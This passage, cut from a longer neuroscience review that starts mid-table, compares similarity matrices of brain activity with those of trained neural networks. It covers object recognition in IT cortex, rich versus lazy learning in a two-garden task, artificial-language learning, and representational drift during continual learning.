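| Reweighted layers plus three category scores | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The convolutional network had learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its match with IT rose from layer 1 to layer 7, where it came close to the lower estimate of the ceiling, then fell at the output. But the network differed from the other models in both architecture and training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

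For the last row of the table, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte trained classifiers on layer 7 to separate animate from inanimate things, faces from other images, and bodies from other images. They then weighted these three scores and the network's layers so that the combined matrix fitted human IT, and tested the fit on pictures they had left out. The combined matrix also matched monkey IT, although they had not fitted it to monkey data. The same procedure with the 27 simpler models reached only 0.13 for human IT, so those models seemed to lack the necessary features.

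Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte conclude that the combination fully explains their IT data, but this means only that it reached the noise ceiling. A better model could still score up to 0.48. In the fusiform face area, where the lower estimate of the ceiling was just 0.10, HMAX reached the ceiling with a score of 0.13, although it had never learned from labels.

The IT matrix is also somewhat related to what people perceive. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, found that people tend to judge objects as similar if the objects evoke similar patterns in human IT. Early visual cortex and a range of computational models explained these judgments less well.

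In 2025, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues still used this match to illustrate how to compare brains and models. The main change since 2014 has been in the controls. Murphy and colleagues showed in 2024 that a biased similarity measure can produce high scores even with random brain data. More recent work trains otherwise identical models on different objectives to find out which objective produces the match.

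### Brain matrices after learning two tasks

If rich and lazy networks end up with different matrices for the same task, brain recordings can show which kind a trained brain resembles. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (2022), Flesch, Juechems and colleagues taught 32 people to decide whether to plant a tree in either of two gardens. Nobody told the participants that the right choice depended on how dense the branches were in one garden and how dense the leaves were in the other. Their accuracy rose from 64% before training to 88% in the scanner.

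Flesch and colleagues compared the brain data with three main hypotheses. In the grid model, the brain represents both features in both gardens. In the orthogonal model, it keeps only the relevant feature and uses a separate axis for each garden. In the parallel model, both gardens share a single axis that runs from "don't plant" to "plant". If we code dense as 1 and sparse as −1, assume that dense means "plant", and leave out a constant for the difference between gardens, the squared distances are:

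| Pair | Grid | Orthogonal | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same garden, different relevant feature | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Same garden, different irrelevant feature | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Same tree in both gardens, same decision | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Same tree in both gardens, opposite decisions | 0 | 2 | 4 |

They also trained ReLU networks on a simplified version of the task. Networks with large initial weights learned up to ten times faster and ended with the grid. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* explains that the grid appears because expanding the inputs at random approximately preserves their similarities. Networks with small initial weights ended with the orthogonal arrangement and handled noisy inputs better.

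The rich networks separated the two tasks by gating. For many hidden units, the weights from the two context inputs had opposite signs, so each was active in one context and silent in the other. Up to about 60% of the units responded in only one task. Silencing them reduced accuracy to about 70%, while silencing the units that were insensitive to context did not reduce it.

In the human brain, the orthogonal model fitted best in three areas of the frontal and parietal lobes, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. In early visual cortex, the best-fitting model based dissimilarity mainly on branch density, whichever garden the tree was in. Participants whose frontal and parietal matrices were closer to the orthogonal model kept the two rules apart better, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.38.

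The dimensionality of the brain patterns fits the rich account less well. Rich networks used fewer dimensions than lazy ones, but the frontal and parietal patterns needed 15 to 19 components to explain 95% of the variance, compared with 9 in early visual cortex. Noise may account for some of those components, since two were enough to detect the orthogonal structure.

Flesch and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from the frontal eye fields of two monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots. The orthogonal model fitted one monkey best, while a matrix based on a single feature fitted the other. (Flesch and colleagues published a correction later that year that swapped the labels "colour" and "motion" in the figures.) In the first monkey, the matrix looked more like a grid early in each trial and became task-specific only later. A matrix can therefore change within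 a second without any learning.

The human scans took place only after training, so they show a matrix like that of a rich network, but not how it developed. They also don't show how strong the initial synapses were. Flesch and colleagues got the same arrangement from large initial weights by penalizing large weights.

Some evidence suggests that people differ in how they learn. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (2025) uses rich networks to model people who lump similar tasks together and lazy networks to model people who keep them separate. But the evidence is behavioural, so it doesn't show that the similarity matrices of their brain activity differ.

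In *NeuroLens*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 53 daily recordings from a mouse as it learned over three months to turn a wheel towards a stimulus. The number of recorded cells varied between 159 and 498, so they trained a network to map each day's activity into a common space. In that space, the activity patterns for the two choices became progressively more orthogonal. This result comes from one animal, and the mapping network may also have affected the angles, because its training encourages activity to spread evenly over all directions. Computing a similarity matrix from each day's raw recordings would be a useful check.

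### Language learners and language models

In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (May 2026), Yang, Yu and colleagues taught 102 adults an artificial language over seven days. On the first day, the participants judged whether sentences were grammatical and received feedback while in an fMRI scanner.

Yang and colleagues also trained small Transformers with the same architecture on the language. One learned to predict the next word, one learned from labels whether a sentence was grammatical, and a third learned both tasks. The researchers included an untrained model's matrix, sentence length and experimental block in their regressions, so that none of these could account for a match.

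The prediction model explained the most unique variance in the brain data, even though the participants' task was to judge grammar. It matched the data better than the other models in 8 of 12 brain networks. Another model learned grammar from rewards and reached 96% accuracy on average, but its matrix did not significantly match the brain data.

Repeating each model with ten random seeds made the result for prediction more convincing and the result for grammar less convincing. Both models' matrices were similar across seeds, with average correlations of about 0.71 for prediction and 0.77 for grammar. The brain maps of where each model matched had average correlations across seeds of about 0.86 for prediction, but only about 0.12 for grammar. Different seeds of a model can therefore produce similar matrices but match different parts of the brain.

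Yang and colleagues then examined how the match changed as the models trained. They subtracted each sentence's activity at one checkpoint from its activity at the next and computed a dissimilarity matrix from these changes. For the prediction model, early changes matched sensory areas best, and later changes increasingly matched the language network and the default mode network, a group of regions involved in more abstract processing. This shift was weaker and came later in the grammar model.

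The brain data came from the first day throughout, so the result doesn't show that people's brains went through the same stages. The matrix of changes is also different from the change in the RSM. If D is the change in activity between two checkpoints, the RSM changes by

D^T D + H^T D + D^T H,

while the inner products of the changes are only D^T D. Suppose a layer with two hidden units rotates by an angle α. The RSM stays the same, but D^T D is 2(1 − cos α) times the RSM. It then has exactly the structure that the layer already had, although no similarity has changed. Comparing the brain with the RSM at each checkpoint as well would show how much this matters.

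The grammar model was more useful for predicting how well individual learners would do. When Yang and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's early answers, the models' predictions for new sentences on day 7 correlated with the participants' scores at 0.27. Adding brain activity related to the grammar model raised the correlation to 0.43, while adding activity related to the prediction model gave no significant improvement. However, the two kinds of brain activity did about equally well (0.27 and 0.26) in a simpler regression that predicted the scores of new participants, so the grammar model's advantage may depend on the method.

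### Why neurons can drift while the matrix stays constant

The responses of single neurons keep changing even when nothing new is being learned, which is called representational drift. *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization* describes how their tuning shifts gradually in constant environments, long after the brain has formed a good representation.

Qin and colleagues (2023) proposed a model in which the similarity matrix stays nearly constant. Neurons that are active together strengthen their connections, while inhibition keeps the output neurons from all responding alike. Learning rules of this kind can make the similarities between outputs match those between inputs, roughly by minimising

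‖X^T X − H^T H‖².

This objective depends on the activity H only through the RSM, so with linear units, every rotation of H is equally good. Random changes in the synapses shift the activity in all directions. Learning corrects the shifts that alter the similarities but not the rotations, so rotations accumulate.

The effect appears even with two hidden units. If their activity has rotated by a Gaussian random angle with mean zero and variance σ², the average cosine between an item's current pattern and its original one is e^(−σ²/2). This falls to 0.61 when σ² is 1 and to 0.14 when it is 4, yet the RSM never changes. The model by Qin and colleagues is more complex because its neurons respond to positions in space, but the result is similar. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues describe the tuning of single neurons as changing dramatically while the similarities between positions stay almost the same.

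A constant similarity matrix doesn't by itself explain why behaviour stays stable. After a rotation, the old readout will generally fail, so either the next layer has to keep adjusting or the drift has to avoid the directions that layer reads from.

Minimising the mismatch doesn't guarantee a constant matrix either. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out that if the stimuli are symmetric, as directions on a circle are, the individual similarities can change while the total mismatch stays the same.

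### Recordings that agree and disagree

Neuroscientists have found drift in the hippocampus and in parietal, visual, auditory and olfactory cortex. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) cites several studies in which single neurons changed but population activity kept a stable low-dimensional structure. One of them, by Keinath and colleagues (2022), found that the mouse hippocampus preserved its representation of context despite drift. A stable low-dimensional structure is a weaker finding than a constant similarity matrix, because items could still change places within the same few dimensions.

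However, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth cite evidence that the matrix itself changes over time in cortex, including recordings from olfactory cortex by Schoonover and colleagues (2021).

To judge whether a matrix has changed between days, one has to know how reliable it was on each day. Suppose the matrices from two days correlate at 0.6, and repeated measurements within each day correlate at 0.75. Dividing 0.6 by 0.75 gives an estimated correlation of 0.8 without noise. The tuning of single neurons needs the same correction. Each entry of the matrix averages over many neurons, so it is less noisy than any one neuron's tuning. This can make the matrix look more stable than the tuning even if both have changed equally.

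Two studies of mouse visual cortex suggest that drift isn't simply a random rotation. In *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, drift was strongest along the directions in which activity was already strongest, and the most active neurons tended to become less active. Some of that decline could be regression to the mean, since noise makes some neurons look more active than usual on the first day. Randomly silencing units while training an image network produced a very similar pattern of drift.

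In *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, mice wore goggles that limited what they saw to a narrow range of orientations. Neurons' preferred orientations drifted by about as much as usual, but the goggles biased the direction of the drift. In the study's model, most of the drift comes from random changes in synapses, which experience normally counteracts. If many neurons shift towards the same orientations, the similarities between responses to different orientations will probably change, so the matrix may stay stable only if the environment does.

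### Drift in networks that keep learning

Most models of drift involve a single task, but animals keep learning new ones. In August 2026, Si and Qin tested how different ways of protecting old knowledge affect drift. They trained an image network on a sequence of 20 tasks, each with five classes of photographs, and used pictures from the first task as a fixed probe set.

| Method | What it does | Earlier tasks | Drift |
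|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | nothing to protect old tasks | mostly forgotten | not separable from forgetting |
| Elastic weight consolidation | penalises changes to important weights | kept, but new tasks learned poorly | almost none |
| Learning without Forgetting | keeps the old outputs similar | partly kept | intermediate |
| Replay | mixes in stored examples | kept best | gradual |

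With replay, the activation vectors for the probe pictures changed substantially, but their similarity matrix changed much less. In the last three of the network's four stages, CKA was between 0.87 and 0.97 from one task to the next. After 19 further tasks it was still about 0.68 to 0.80. The first stage was less stable, with a CKA of about 0.64 even between neighbouring checkpoints.

Much of the drift was therefore compatible with a rotation, but the matrix did change, whereas it stays constant in the model of Qin and colleagues. The CKA values are also not debiased, so a comparison with shuffled pictures would help.

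Activity also drifted in a recurrent network that learned 18 cognitive tasks with replay, though nearly all of its accuracies stayed at 0.95 or above. After 17 further tasks, the average activity of its units in a trial correlated at about 0.63 with the original, and the time course of single units at only about 0.43.

To test whether drift helps with new learning, Si and Qin added a penalty during replay for changes in the first task's activation vectors. A stronger penalty reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task unchanged, but the network learned new tasks less well. The penalty also applies to rotations, which don't change the similarities between vectors. Penalising only changes in the RSM would show whether new learning requires these vectors to move relative to each other, or just requires some freedom to rotate them together.

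Si and Qin caution that the methods differed in how well they learned, and that the experiment doesn't show that drift is useful in itself. Drift may only be a side effect of the weight changes required for new learning. The experiment also doesn't show that replay causes drift in brains.

### Does a matching matrix mean a shared computation?

Similar matrices don't show that a brain and a model compute in the same way. In Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's data, a single number per picture, the animate–inanimate score, matched human IT as well as the network's best layer did. Any system that separates animals from objects will achieve part of that match, however it separates them. A mismatch is also ambiguous, because networks that compute the same function can have different matrices. Even a perfect match at one moment wouldn't predict how a brain will learn afterward, because learning also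 depends on the gradients.

The best reply is to use the matrix to decide between hypotheses that make different predictions, then test the favoured one in other ways. The grid, orthogonal and parallel arrangements that Flesch and colleagues considered could all support correct decisions, but they would produce different distances in the matrix. Their gating account also makes predictions about single neurons. In the monkey whose matrix matched the orthogonal arrangement, about 65% of the responsive neurons were selective for the relevant feature in one of the two tasks, much as in the rich networks.

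This is much better evidence than a high correlation alone, but it can't exclude explanations that nobody has tested. For example, attention might suppress the irrelevant feature before it reaches prefrontal cortex, which would produce the same matrix without any gating there. Silencing the task-specific neurons could help to decide between these explanations. In the rich networks, this caused errors only when the two tasks required different answers, so if prefrontal cortex does the gating, silencing these neurons in an animal should produce the same pattern of errors.
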